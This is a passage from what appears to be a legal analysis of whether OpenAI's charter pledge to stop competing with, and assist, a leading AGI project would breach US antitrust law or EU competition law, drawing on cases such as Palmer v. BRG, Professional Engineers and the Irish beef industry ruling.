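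OpenAI would also have to explain why it stopped competing. American judges treat conduct that would make no business sense for a company acting alone as a sign of an agreement, and abandoning its main line of research would seem to fit that description. The charter would give OpenAI an independent reason to stop, and the rule that its directors put the mission first would help too. A plaintiff would point to OpenAI's more recent praise of competition and to the 12 September interview in which Altman said the industry had to put egos and competition aside. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, took him to be suggesting that a coordinated plan might come soon.

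OpenAI could improve its position by keeping the people who take part in joint safety talks out of the decision to stop, and by recording its evidence and reasons at the time. Hua and Belfield argue that in Europe, if several laboratories had adopted similar pledges by then, OpenAI would have to show that it decided to withdraw on its own and was not carrying out a shared plan. They suggest letting each company choose how to carry out its pledge, without discussing or disclosing the rules it sets.

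The leader could end up with a monopoly, but that would not make OpenAI's exit unlawful. American law punishes companies that gain or keep a monopoly by improper means, and in the 1945 *Alcoa* case Judge Learned Hand accepted that a company may have monopoly "thrust upon it". The leader could still break the law if it used improper means to keep its monopoly.

Moving staff to safety research is a milder step, and OpenAI could reverse it more easily. But outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the company had stopped competing. Training models on people's judgments of their answers began partly as safety research, and it later made ChatGPT pleasant enough to attract millions of users. A larger safety team might therefore improve OpenAI's products even if the company trained no bigger models.

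Like any other employer, the leader may hire researchers who leave OpenAI. But if OpenAI timed its dismissals to match the leader's job offers, or gave the leader a list of its best people, the two companies would be arranging a transfer of staff. OpenAI also should not ask the leader which safety problems its staff should work on, but it could choose them from published research and the leader's public reports.

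### Assisting alone

Felstead thinks the promise to "start assisting" is what takes the pledge beyond unilateral conduct, because the leader would presumably have to consent to being helped. Most useful help would require consent, but OpenAI could do some things without asking, such as sharing safety research. In its charter, OpenAI already commits to driving the broad adoption of such research, and expects sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important as it publishes less of its other work.

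OpenAI could publish its methods for detecting deception in models, for example, or release its testing software under a licence open to everyone. The leader could then use them without contacting OpenAI. OpenAI could also test the leader's public models and publish the faults it finds. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, though they arranged that exercise together.

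OpenAI would lose the protection of acting alone if it gave the leader an early copy, adapted its tools to the leader's unreleased systems, or accepted results in return. Such small favours are not necessarily illegal, but when a company has just stopped competing, they look like part of a bargain that included the halt.

The leader might want computing capacity more than any other help, and OpenAI would have plenty to spare if it had halted its largest training runs. Renting it to the leader would require a contract. OpenAI could reduce the antitrust risk by offering the capacity publicly at market prices and accepting the best bid, but a third laboratory might then win it. If OpenAI reserved the capacity for the leader, the leader would be paying a competitor that had just withdrawn.

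OpenAI could publish the weights of its best model, which would help the leading project a great deal but would help careless laboratories and criminals just as much. The same is true of most research that would bring AGI closer, so a safety-minded company would have to publish only what is safe for everyone to have. That would exclude much of the assistance OpenAI probably had in mind when it wrote the charter.

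### What acting alone would cost

Stopping alone would be OpenAI's safest legal option, but it might do little to end the race, depending on OpenAI's position. If OpenAI were close behind the leader and the other laboratories were a year behind, its exit would give the leader about a year to test its systems under less pressure. If OpenAI were third, its exit would not lengthen the leader's advantage, because the laboratory in second place would still be just behind.

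If OpenAI stopped competing, many of its customers and researchers would choose a company other than the leader. The leader might then face one competitor fewer but a stronger one in second place. OpenAI could prevent this by steering its customers and staff towards the leader, but it would probably need the leader's cooperation.

The leader would also be free to use the extra time however it liked, because OpenAI could not ask it to promise to spend that time on safety work. OpenAI would have to rely on its earlier judgment that the leader was value-aligned and safety-conscious. If that judgment was wrong, OpenAI could only start competing again from behind.

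OpenAI could limit that last danger by making the halt reversible. It could keep its research team together, continue its safety work and review the public evidence every few months. But a leader that expects OpenAI to come back has less reason to slow down, and only a binding promise would fully reassure it. OpenAI could make that promise only by signing the kind of contract that the charter provides for.

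## Whether a stop-and-assist contract is an illegal agreement not to compete in the United States

If OpenAI signed a stop-and-assist contract, the contract itself would be an agreement, so an American court would not have to infer one from speeches and timing. The court could go straight to the other question under section 1 of the Sherman Act, whether the restraint was unreasonable. The parties would mostly dispute which test to apply. OpenAI would almost certainly lose under the per se rule, which ignores its reasons for the restraint, but would have some chance under the rule of reason.

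### Felstead's argument

Felstead seems to have discussed the pledge more than anyone else writing about American law, though only briefly. He argues that the leading project would presumably have to consent to OpenAI's help, so a court might find that carrying out the pledge amounted to an agreement between competitors to limit the production and release of a product. He says only that the clause "could" raise antitrust issues, because so much depends on facts that nobody has yet.

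He also promised a separate paper on the clause, comparing American, European and Australian law, but it does not seem to have come out. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, March 2026) repeats the 2025 argument almost word for word, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, June 2026) discusses coordinated pauses without mentioning the clause. Other American commentators have also concentrated on pauses and safety standards, so their arguments apply only partly to the pledge.

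Felstead's conclusion looks right, but he may be wrong to classify the pledge as an output restriction, in which competitors typically agree to make less so that the price goes up. OpenAI's exit might not reduce the total supply, because the leader could rent OpenAI's idle chips and take on its subscribers. Market allocation, in which competitors agree who will serve which customers, fits better. Felstead covers it separately, using the example of two laboratories that agree that one will serve businesses and the other consumers. In a stop-and-assist contract, one laboratory would get both groups. A plaintiff would not need to show that total supply fell, and could rely on a Supreme Court case with very similar facts.

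### The bar-review case

American law graduates have to pass a state bar examination before they can practise, and many pay for a course to prepare for it. In Georgia in the late 1970s, the two main providers were BRG and the publisher Harcourt Brace Jovanovich (HBJ), the largest provider in the country. They competed hard from 1977 to 1979. In early 1980 they made a deal that gave BRG the exclusive right to sell HBJ's materials in Georgia under HBJ's trade name, Bar/Bri. HBJ agreed not to compete in Georgia, and BRG agreed not to compete with HBJ elsewhere. HBJ would receive $100 for each student BRG enrolled, plus 40 per cent of revenue above $350. The price of BRG's course immediately rose from $150 to over $400.

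The fee alone would have pushed the price up. If the 40 per cent applied to each student's payment, BRG would have kept only $50 of the old $150 price, and would have had to charge $250 to keep $150 again. At $400, HBJ took $120 and BRG kept $280, so both companies were much better off than when they competed.

Students sued and lost in the lower courts. The appeals court thought that price fixing required an explicit agreement on prices, or at least a right to be consulted about them, and that competitors could divide markets between them unless they were splitting one in which both had competed. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), the Supreme Court reversed, holding that the agreement was "unlawful on its face".

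| *Palmer* | A stop-and-assist contract |
|---|---|
| HBJ stopped selling its course in Georgia | OpenAI stops developing frontier models, and perhaps stops selling them |
| HBJ licensed its materials and trade name to BRG | OpenAI gives the leader research, staff, chips or model weights |
| BRG promised not to compete with HBJ outside Georgia | The charter asks for no such promise from the leader |
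| HBJ took a fee per student and a share of revenue | The charter does not mention payment |
| The price more than doubled | Unknown, though the remaining laboratories would limit any rise |

The missing payment is the difference that helps OpenAI most. The Supreme Court relied on both the revenue-sharing formula and the price increase to infer that the companies meant to raise prices. If OpenAI took no money, it would gain nothing from higher prices, and that inference would be hard to draw.

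But the Court had a second ground that did not depend on the money. It said the lower courts were also wrong about market allocation, which is illegal whether competitors split a market they share or reserve one market for each. OpenAI might reply that it would be reserving nothing for itself, so there would be no allocation. That reply seems weak, because ChatGPT subscribers would not benefit from OpenAI receiving nothing, just as students in Atlanta did not benefit from HBJ being free to sell courses in Florida.

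OpenAI could also point out that HBJ and BRG were the two main providers in Georgia, whereas Google and SpaceXAI would still be competing with the leader. That difference would matter a great deal under the rule of reason but not under the per se rule. The fact that nobody has built AGI yet would not help OpenAI much either. HBJ was already selling a course when it left, but OpenAI also sells products that depend on the research it would stop, and courts apply section 1 to companies that are only potential competitors.

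The contract's wording would also resemble that of HBJ's covenant, which FindLaw reproduces in a footnote to the opinion. The covenant barred HBJ from helping to "own, manage, operate, join, invest, control, or participate in" any business preparing candidates for the Georgia exam. The leader would probably want an equally broad ban, because otherwise OpenAI could close its laboratory and put its money and researchers into a third one.

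The justices decided *Palmer* in a short unsigned opinion without hearing argument. Justice Marshall dissented because he thought such summary decisions were unfair to the parties, though he agreed that the appeals court appeared to have erred. *Antitrust Developments in 1990-91*, a law journal's review of the period, presents the decision as a refusal to undermine the per se rule against price fixing and market allocation. The justices evidently found the case easy, which would hurt a company with similar facts. But they did not explain why the licence to BRG failed to justify the promise not to compete, and OpenAI's lawyers would have to argue that point.

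### Good reasons and payments

The companies in *United States v. Topco* (1972) had a better justification than HBJ. About 25 small and medium-sized supermarket chains had set up Topco to buy goods they could sell under a shared brand, as the big national chains did with their own brands. Each member could sell Topco goods only in its own territory, which the trial judge found helped the members compete against the national chains. The Supreme Court held the territories illegal anyway, and would not weigh the lost competition between members against stronger competition with other chains. It said private companies could not give up competition in one part of the economy because they thought this would promote more of it in a more important part.

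OpenAI would be asking for more than Topco did, because it would be giving up competition for a goal other than competition. Still, *Topco* is a weaker precedent than it looks. Judges and scholars have criticised it for decades, and in 1986 a federal appeals court in Washington said that later Supreme Court decisions had effectively overruled it, so far as it condemned every restraint between competitors. The Supreme Court nonetheless relied on *Topco* in *Palmer* four years later. The safest reading is that *Topco* still governs agreements to divide markets, and that courts have become more willing to ask whether the companies were also doing something useful together.

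*FTC v. Actavis* (2013) concerned money paid to a competitor for staying out of a market. Solvay sold AndroGel, a patented testosterone gel. Actavis, which had developed a cheaper copy, agreed to keep it off the market until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired. Actavis also agreed to promote AndroGel to urologists, and Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The FTC alleged that the promotion was worth little and that the money was for the delay.

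In *Actavis*, the Supreme Court held that a patent holder's payment to settle with a rival that agrees to stay off the market can violate antitrust law, but it told the lower courts to use the rule of reason. If Solvay's patent was valid and Actavis's gel infringed it, Solvay already had the right to keep Actavis out, and a settlement might only reflect that right. The leading AGI project has no such right against OpenAI, so OpenAI could not use *Actavis* to escape the per se rule. The decision would mainly help a plaintiff argue that a payment for OpenAI's "assistance" was really for its agreement to stop competing. The Court said a large payment is more suspicious when it greatly exceeds the litigation costs it avoids and has no convincing explanation, such as services of real value. If the leading project paid several billion dollars for some safety software and a year of consulting, a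 judge would probably conclude that it was paying OpenAI to stop competing.

### The ancillary restraint test

Companies often promise not to compete as part of a useful deal, and courts have long allowed this. In *Addyston Pipe* (1898), Judge William Howard Taft accepted that a business partner could promise not to compete with the partnership, since the partners' main purpose was to run a business together. He ruled against the pipe manufacturers in the case because their contract's only purpose was to avoid competing.

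A modern example is *Polk Bros. v. Forest City* (1985), which Felstead also cites. An appliance retailer and a home-improvement retailer wanted to build a store side by side, so that each would attract customers for the other. They agreed not to sell some of each other's products. A lower court considered the agreement unlawful and refused to enforce it, but an appeals court reversed. Judge Frank Easterbrook applied the rule of reason because the appliance retailer would not have shared the site with a direct competitor. The arrangement gave customers a new store.

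A court applying the test goes through three steps:

1. It looks for a legitimate project or transaction that would be worth doing without the promise not to compete. If there is none, the restraint is naked and the per se rule applies.
2. It checks that the promise serves the project and is subordinate to it.
3. It asks whether the promise is reasonably necessary to the project's benefits for competition, given how much it covers and how long it lasts.

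A promise that passes all three steps is an ancillary restraint, which the court still has to judge under the rule of reason. In *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021), the federal appeals court for California applied essentially this test to an agreement between two healthcare staffing companies. AMN had subcontracted work to Aya on condition that Aya did not recruit AMN's employees. The court accepted the condition because it protected AMN from losing staff to the company it was working with.

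The Justice Department and the FTC took nearly the same approach in their 2000 guidelines. They applied the rule of reason to a limit on competition that was reasonably related to an efficient integration of the companies' activities and reasonably necessary to achieve its benefits. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) notes that many defence lawyers valued the guidelines when advising clients, but with a few exceptions the guidelines did not catch on. The agencies withdrew them in 2024, but the test remains because it comes from the courts.

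The second step is difficult for OpenAI because its charter presents ending the competition as the purpose of the pledge. OpenAI would need a contract in which the assistance was the main project and the promise to stop was a condition that made it workable.

### Three drafts of the contract

Suppose the leader paid OpenAI $50 billion to stop training frontier models for five years. The per se rule would apply because the two companies would have no joint project, even if OpenAI's foundation spent every dollar on curing diseases. Describing the money as compensation for cancelled data centres would not help. A contract in which OpenAI simply promised to stop, without payment, would also fail at the first step, because HBJ's fee was only part of what was wrong with its deal. Adding a few days of safety advice would not make the contract a joint project.

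**Exit with a technology licence.** OpenAI would license its model weights and training methods to the leader and promise to leave the field. The licence is a real transaction, and the leader might build a better system with it, so this draft could pass the first step. It would probably fail the third, because companies routinely license technology while continuing to compete, and OpenAI could hand over everything in the licence without closing its own laboratory. *Palmer* also weighs against this draft, because the agreement there was unlawful even though it included an exclusive licence from HBJ.

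OpenAI could make this draft easier to defend by promising less. For example, it could agree for two years not to license other laboratories the weights it licenses to the leader, if the leader would otherwise have no reason to spend heavily on adapting them. But OpenAI would still be free to train new models, so this would not fulfill its pledge to stop competing.

**Exit with pooled research.** In the third draft, OpenAI would send several hundred researchers and a large share of its chips to a joint team that would test and improve the leader's unreleased systems. This draft has the best chance of being judged under the rule of reason, because both companies would contribute to something neither could do alone. Some restrictions would be easy to justify, such as the leader insisting that researchers who had seen its secrets not go straight back to work on OpenAI's next model.

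To justify a halt across the whole company, OpenAI would have to argue that the leader would never open its laboratory to a company that was still racing against it. That is plausible for a system close to AGI. A plaintiff would answer that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 while they were competing, and that the companies could separate the joint team from the rest of OpenAI. Felstead points out that the 2025 tests covered only public models, which weakens them as evidence. OpenAI would still need proof that the leader had refused anything less than a full halt. A memo by OpenAI's own lawyers predicting a refusal would carry little weight.

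The halt should also end when the joint work ends. If the contract barred OpenAI from competing for ten years but the project lasted only two, a court would probably treat the extra eight years as a naked restraint. Companies commonly defend longer promises when they sell a business, and courts have separate rules for joint ventures, but a stop-and-assist contract need not involve a sale or a joint venture.

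### The case for the rule of reason

OpenAI could also argue that the per se rule does not suit its contract, whether or not the promise to stop was ancillary. It could cite Felstead's suggestion that frontier AI may be "different in kind", since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. Judges created the per se rule for practices whose effects they know from long experience, and they have never ruled on a contract meant to prevent an AGI disaster. They have also made an exception for industries that could not offer their product without agreements between competitors. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because teams must agree on some rules to play each other, though it still struck the limits down.

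The Court rejected a similar novelty argument in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), where doctors who had agreed on maximum fees argued that judges had little antitrust experience with medicine. The Court replied that the per se rule did not need a fresh justification for every industry. Judges need to know the type of agreement, and they know agreements to leave a market very well. The comparison with football does little more to help OpenAI, because a football team cannot play a match by itself, while several laboratories have built frontier models by themselves. To use the exception, OpenAI would have to persuade a judge that nobody can build AGI safely while the race continues. Experts disagree about that, and the judge would have to accept it just to decide which test applies.

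The real integration in the pooled-research draft is a better argument for it than novelty. Judges recognise that customers may benefit when competitors combine staff, chips and results and share the risk of failure. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks that laboratories have more room for collective safety work than the argument over an antitrust waiver suggests. He is probably right about joint testing, but a contract in which one of the laboratories stops competing goes much further.

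In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about companies that agree to slow the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. Most opposed a special exemption, and several thought the rule of reason could handle genuine cooperation. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Slowing releases restrains competition less than OpenAI's pledge to stop competing, so even the experts who trusted the rule of reason might not have applied it to the pledge.

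A court may also take a middle course, called a "quick look", if someone with only a basic grasp of economics could see that an agreement would harm customers. The court then skips the detailed proof of harm and asks the companies to justify the agreement. This could easily happen to the pooled-research draft if the promise to stop went far beyond the joint work.

### What OpenAI would have to prove

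Under the full rule of reason, the plaintiffs would first have to prove substantial harm to competition, a step at which plaintiffs often fail. They would have a fairly good case against a stop-and-assist contract, since OpenAI is one of the few companies at the frontier. They could offer evidence that customers switch between ChatGPT and the leader's products, that each company cuts prices or improves its models in response to the other, or that the leader raised its prices after OpenAI stopped competing.

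OpenAI would want the court to count as many remaining competitors as possible. In the 2000 guidelines, the agencies said they would generally not challenge a research collaboration if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. Felstead doubts that this "safety zone" would help frontier laboratories. If Anthropic were the leader, OpenAI might name Google, SpaceXAI and Meta as the three. But the pledge takes effect only when the leader is close to AGI, and if the others were a year behind, they might not be close substitutes. The zone also never covered agreements that were illegal per se, and the agencies have withdrawn it.

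If the plaintiffs proved harm, OpenAI and the leader would have to show a benefit to competition. Their simplest argument would be that OpenAI's engineers and chips had helped the leader release a better product sooner. That argument would be awkward for OpenAI, because it wrote the pledge to give the leader more time for safety precautions.

The plaintiffs could then propose less harmful ways to get the same benefit, such as having OpenAI publish its safety research, rent out its chips, or lend a testing team while the rest of the company carried on. The companies would not have to prove that they had chosen the least restrictive arrangement possible. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court said that judges should not second-guess businesses over small differences. However, there is more than a small difference between lending a team and closing a laboratory.

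### Safety as a reason not to compete

OpenAI's real justification would be that competition makes AGI more dangerous. The Supreme Court heard a very similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to compete on price, so clients had to choose an engineer before they could discuss fees. The society argued that engineers who bid against each other would submit deceptively low prices, do inferior work to stay within them and endanger the public.

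The Court rejected the argument without considering whether it was true. It called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the country. It also said that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

It is hard to see how OpenAI could distinguish this case. The charter's worry about a race resembles the engineers' worry about low bids, since both are worries that competition will compromise safety. O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, notes the close analogy in a footnote. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) says that courts have consistently rejected defences based on safety. Its many authors included OpenAI employees, so people at OpenAI have known about the problem since at least 2020.

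Felstead's reply that AI might be different in kind is less convincing against this case than against the per se rule generally, because the engineers also warned of harm to third parties, such as people who would drive over a badly designed bridge. AGI could do far more damage than a bridge, but that is a difference of scale, and the Court did not say that a large enough danger would change its answer. It said that arguments against competition belonged before Congress. One expert on the Chamber of Commerce's panel thought the decision arguably stops courts from weighing safety benefits against competitive harm at all.

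OpenAI's lawyers would try to use the Court's acceptance in the opinion that professional rules can sometimes promote competition. O'Keefe has traced this idea through later cases to see whether AI engineers could agree not to build unsafe systems. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists refused to send X-rays to insurers and claimed to be protecting patients. They lost, partly because they were in effect arguing that well-informed customers would make bad choices. But in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Court required a fuller analysis of a ban on certain discount advertising, since patients find it hard to judge a dentist's claims.

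O'Keefe draws three conditions from these cases for a professional rule to be judged under the rule of reason. The rule should come from a professional body, not directly affect price or output, and correct a market failure, such as customers knowing much less than the professionals. He claims only that there is a respectable argument for this, and says such a rule might still be found illegal.

The pledge does not clearly meet any of the conditions. OpenAI is a company, it would be contracting with a competitor, and it would stop producing altogether. O'Keefe's proposed rule would forbid engineers from building unsafe systems but leave every laboratory free to build safe ones. The pledge would require OpenAI to stop even if its systems were as safe as the leader's, as long as the leader was closer to AGI.

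Even a professional body with sincere motives can avoid the per se rule and still lose the case. The American Medical Association had told doctors not to associate professionally with chiropractors, whose methods it considered unscientific. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), an appeals court agreed that the association's concern for patients took the dispute out of the per se rule, but ordered a new trial because of errors in the first, which the association had won. The association lost the second trial, where the judge found that it could have pursued its concern in a less restrictive way, such as by educating the public.

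### Safety as product quality

A better defence would be that the contract gives customers a better product, rather than that competition is dangerous. Judges accept quality as a benefit to competition, and a model that does not leak its users' files or that resists hijacking by strangers is better for the person paying for it. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court said that private safety standards can have significant benefits for competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the process keeps out people with an interest in stifling competitors.

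O'Keefe adds that the benefits must reach consumers in the market, so a lower risk of catastrophe for the general public would not count. OpenAI might answer that an AGI disaster that harmed everyone would harm its subscribers too. That is a fair point, and no court seems to have considered it. A judge might still say that subscribers would receive this protection as members of the public, not as customers, and that the engineers' safety defense failed even though their clients could also have been hurt by a bridge collapse.

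OpenAI would also have to explain why customers would get a safer product with fewer companies competing to supply it. If customers can tell which models are safe, laboratories have a reason to compete on safety, and OpenAI's exit would weaken that reason. Otherwise, the market has the kind of problem considered in *California Dental*, in which customers have difficulty judging quality. Published test results and shared standards would address that problem directly, while removing a laboratory would not help customers judge the remaining ones.

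The quality argument is therefore a much stronger defense of OpenAI's promise to assist than of its promise to stop. It could support joint testing, shared methods for detecting deception, and a limited promise to keep the leader's secrets out of OpenAI's own products. A court might well allow all three but strike out the clause requiring OpenAI to close its laboratory.

### A charitable purpose

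Finally, OpenAI could argue that it was leaving the market for the public's benefit and had nothing to gain from harming anyone. Its foundation is a charity, its company has a public mission, and its directors must disregard stockholders' financial interests on safety issues.

The best authority for this is *United States v. Brown University* (1993). The eight Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had agreed to give financial aid only to students who needed it. They also met each year to decide how much a family should pay when a student was admitted to more than one of them. When the Justice Department sued, the Ivy League universities settled and MIT went to trial. The trial judge applied an abbreviated antitrust analysis, called a "quick look", and found a violation.

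The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that charging tuition is commerce even when a charity does it, so MIT was not exempt from antitrust law. But it refused to apply the per se rule, because the universities claimed to have acted for unselfish reasons and did not seem to be raising their revenue. It told the trial judge to reconsider the case and fully weigh whether the agreement had improved the universities' quality and given poorer students more choice. The parties settled first, so nobody knows whether MIT would have won.

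OpenAI could fairly claim that an unpaid exit would be even less selfish than the universities' agreement, which kept them from bidding against each other for the best students. But the leader would probably be a commercial company that gained customers from the deal, and OpenAI is now a for-profit business too. MIT could also argue that the agreement increased choice in the market by letting some students choose a university they could not otherwise afford, whereas OpenAI would be taking a choice away from its customers.

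Where the lawsuit was filed would make some difference, because the Philadelphia court's decisions bind federal judges in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, but not in California, where the subscribers in *Buist* have sued. The Supreme Court has also made the argument harder everywhere. In *Alston*, the NCAA, a nonprofit, asked for more lenient antitrust treatment because its limits on student athletes' benefits served an educational mission. The justices unanimously refused, citing *Professional Engineers*, and said that a request for special treatment on social grounds should go to Congress. OpenAI could still use its mission as evidence that it had not stopped competing in return for a share of the leader's profits. That might help it avoid the per se rule, but the mission would not count as a benefit to competition.

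## How EU competition law treats the pledge and its execution

A safety defence has a better chance in Europe than in the United States, because Article 101(3) would let OpenAI and the leading project try to prove that their contract would make AI safer. In 2021 Hua and Belfield explained what the parties would have to prove, in what is still the fullest published analysis of the pledge. They wrote about "transformative AI", meaning systems that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. That category is broader than AGI, but the legal steps are the same.

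Some of the rules Hua and Belfield applied have changed. In June 2023 the European Commission adopted a new regulation on research agreements and new guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Later that year the Court of Justice narrowed an exception that Hua and Belfield had mentioned as a possible defence.

### Two possible breaches

Hua and Belfield treat the pledge and its execution separately because either could break Article 101. If several laboratories reached an understanding that each would adopt the pledge, they could be in breach immediately, even if none of them ever stopped competing. In a candle-wax cartel case, the EU's General Court held that a shared intention to fix prices was enough, and the Commission did not have to show that anyone had charged more. OpenAI seems to have published its pledge without any such understanding, so its greater risk would come from carrying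 the pledge out.

If OpenAI carried out the pledge together with the leading project, Hua and Belfield would analyse the arrangement as joint research between competitors. This starting point favours the companies, because EU policy encourages competitors to do research together. But a contract that only required OpenAI to close its laboratory would not be joint research.

The companies could not avoid EU law by signing in California. The Commission can act against an agreement made anywhere if it has immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects in the EU, and both companies would have customers there.

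### Which market AGI belongs to

Competition authorities often begin by asking what else a customer could buy, but nobody sells AGI yet. Hua and Belfield could not tell how AGI would arrive, so they analysed two scenarios. If it came as a sudden leap and met a demand that no product had met before, there would be no market shares to add up, so the authorities would look at the competition to invent it. If it developed gradually out of existing models, the companies' shares of existing markets would matter too.

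The gradual account now looks more accurate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) use a vaccine against a virus that previously had none as the example of a new demand. Their example of a replacement is the compact disc, which met the same demand as the vinyl record but belonged to a different market. AGI is more like the compact disc, because OpenAI's charter defines it by the work it can do, and customers already pay for models that do some of that work.

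### The research block exemption

The current block exemption for research, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023), runs for 12 years from July 2023. It covers joint research, where the companies work in one team, hire a third party together, or divide the work between them. It also covers research that one company pays for and another carries out. If OpenAI sent researchers and chips to a joint team with the leader, their contract could qualify.

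Competitors can use the exemption only if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25 per cent when they sign. That market covers the products their research could improve or replace. Hua and Belfield expected the leader's strength in existing technology to push the two companies over the limit, but OpenAI's own share might be enough. Suppose OpenAI had 30 per cent of the market and the leader was a university spin-off with no sales. The spin-off would count as a potential competitor if it was realistically likely to have a product within three years, and the charter's typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. As competitors with a combined share of 30 per cent, they could not use the exemption.

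That would only subject the contract to an individual assessment, not make it unlawful. The conditions still matter because the Commission's general view of research agreements follows them closely.

Under the exemption, OpenAI could promise not to train competing models while the joint project lasted. Once the joint products were on sale, it could also promise not to sell competing ones for as long as the two companies exploited the results together. They could also make the leader the only seller. But a promise to stay out of frontier research after the joint work ended would be a "hardcore restriction", and a promise to withdraw ChatGPT before there was a joint product probably would be too. A single hardcore restriction removes the exemption from the whole contract.

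If the companies exploit the results together, the exemption continues for seven years after the first sale in the EU. Their market share can rise to any level during that time and matters again only afterwards. An AGI developer could therefore come to dominate its market and still have the exemption, provided that its and OpenAI's market share was low enough when they signed.

Another condition, which the leader might dislike, requires that each party have full access to the final results and be free to use them for further research. The leader would have to give OpenAI whatever the joint team had learned about building AGI, even though OpenAI had stopped competing with it. The leader could charge for access, but not so much that OpenAI was in effect shut out.

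The Commission and the national competition authorities can also withdraw the exemption from a particular agreement, but only for the future. One ground is that there were few comparable independent research projects when the companies signed.

### Stopping close to the finish

Without the block exemption, an authority would ask how the contract affected competition. Hua and Belfield think that if AGI were an entirely new product, the contract would probably be a problem where OpenAI and the leader could each have built it alone, both were close to launch, and no other serious competitor remained.

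In its guidelines, the European Commission gives an example that closely resembles the pledge. Two companies have each developed a prototype of a new electronic component, which they expect to sell in about 18 months. Both believe the first component on the market will be a blockbuster and the second company to launch will not recover its investment. They form a joint venture to finish one company's prototype, and the other company abandons its own. They expect to launch in less than a year, and each will then sell the component independently. Nobody else is developing a substitute.

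The Commission would probably prohibit this agreement. The block exemption covers it at first, because the component meets a new demand and the share limit does not apply. But the two companies are at a late stage, and the agreement lets them avoid racing each other. Customers would get the component a few months earlier but lose a second version that was almost ready, so the authorities would probably withdraw the exemption.

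A stop-and-assist contract would look worse than this example in one way, because OpenAI wrote the pledge to give the leader more time, not to speed up the launch. It would look better if Google and SpaceXAI still had serious projects, because the Commission thinks harm is unlikely when enough other companies are doing competing research.

The charter's trigger is very badly timed under competition law. OpenAI would wait until the leading project was probably less than two years from AGI, and if OpenAI was also close, that is when the authorities would be most worried about losing it as a competitor. Hua and Belfield therefore advise companies to cooperate as early as possible. The charter's wording would allow early cooperation, but several years before AGI it would be much harder to tell which project would lead, and OpenAI would have less reason to give up its own.

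The timing would matter less if OpenAI had fallen far behind. If the leader was one year from AGI and OpenAI was five years away, an authority would have trouble arguing that customers had lost a second AGI. The leader would also gain little extra time, because OpenAI had not been putting competitive pressure on it. But customers would still lose a competitor in existing products.

Hua and Belfield suggest that complementary skills could provide another defence. If neither company could do the research alone, doing it together removes no competition between them. The 2011 guidelines said that such agreements would not normally have restrictive effects. *The new EU R&D block exemption and guidelines*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, points out that the 2023 version is more cautious. The reassurance now applies to companies that do not compete and have no market power, which does not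 describe OpenAI. OpenAI could argue instead that neither company could build AGI safely by itself. But when the Commission discusses companies that cannot do research alone, it means companies that lack money, staff or technology, not companies under pressure from a competitor.

### Whether the contract would be a restriction by object

Hua and Belfield list payments for delaying a competing product and limits on output as typical restrictions by object. They do not examine in detail whether a stop-and-assist contract would be one. If it were, the Commission would not need to examine its effects, and the companies would have to justify the contract.

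The closest case concerns Ireland's beef industry, which had more slaughterhouses than it needed. Its ten main processors formed a society to shrink the industry. Under the terms recorded in vLex's *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd and Another*, the companies that agreed to leave, known as "goers", would decommission their plants, keep the land out of beef processing for five years, and not process cattle anywhere on the island for two years. The goers handled 420,000 cattle a year, about a quarter of active capacity. The remaining companies, the "stayers", would lend the society the money to compensate the goers.

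The Irish competition authority sued, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the European Court of Justice for guidance. In *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008), the court held that the scheme was a restriction by object. The processors had argued that they wanted to rescue an industry in crisis, not to harm consumers. The court answered that an agreement can have an anti-competitive object even if it also has legitimate aims, and that the companies could raise those aims only under what is now Article 101(3). The European Commission (2008) welcomed the ruling as confirming that agreements between competitors to cut capacity or production are hardcore restrictions. The society dropped its claim for an exemption in 2011.

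OpenAI would be a goer and the leading project a stayer. OpenAI could argue that it wanted to prevent a disaster, while the processors wanted higher profits. But the Court did not need to find a bad motive, and its reasoning about legitimate aims applies to safety as much as to a struggling industry.

Payment would increase the legal risk, as the Lundbeck case shows. Lundbeck, a Danish drug company, still held patents on ways of making its antidepressant citalopram after the main patent expired. In 2002 it paid four makers of cheaper copies to stay off the market, bought some of their stock to destroy it, and guaranteed one of them a profit. The Commission fined Lundbeck €93.8 million in 2013 and the other companies €52.2 million in total. In 2021 the Court of Justice upheld the decision, including the finding that the deals were restrictions by object. The test is whether the payment can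 be explained by anything other than a shared interest in not competing.

The US Supreme Court held in *Actavis* that similar payments fall under the rule of reason, so EU law is stricter on this point. If the leader paid OpenAI billions of dollars and received little except its departure, the Commission would have an easy case. OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that nobody had started selling AGI, because the companies in *Lundbeck* had not yet entered the market either.

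An unpaid promise could also be a restriction by object. The European Commission says a research agreement restricts competition by object if its main purpose is to serve as a tool for a cartel, for example by delaying products or limiting technical development. It cites its 2021 decision against five car manufacturers that had worked together on a system for cleaning exhaust gases and had agreed not to make it more effective than the law required. The Commission imposed fines of €875 million, although the carmakers had not fixed prices or divided up customers.

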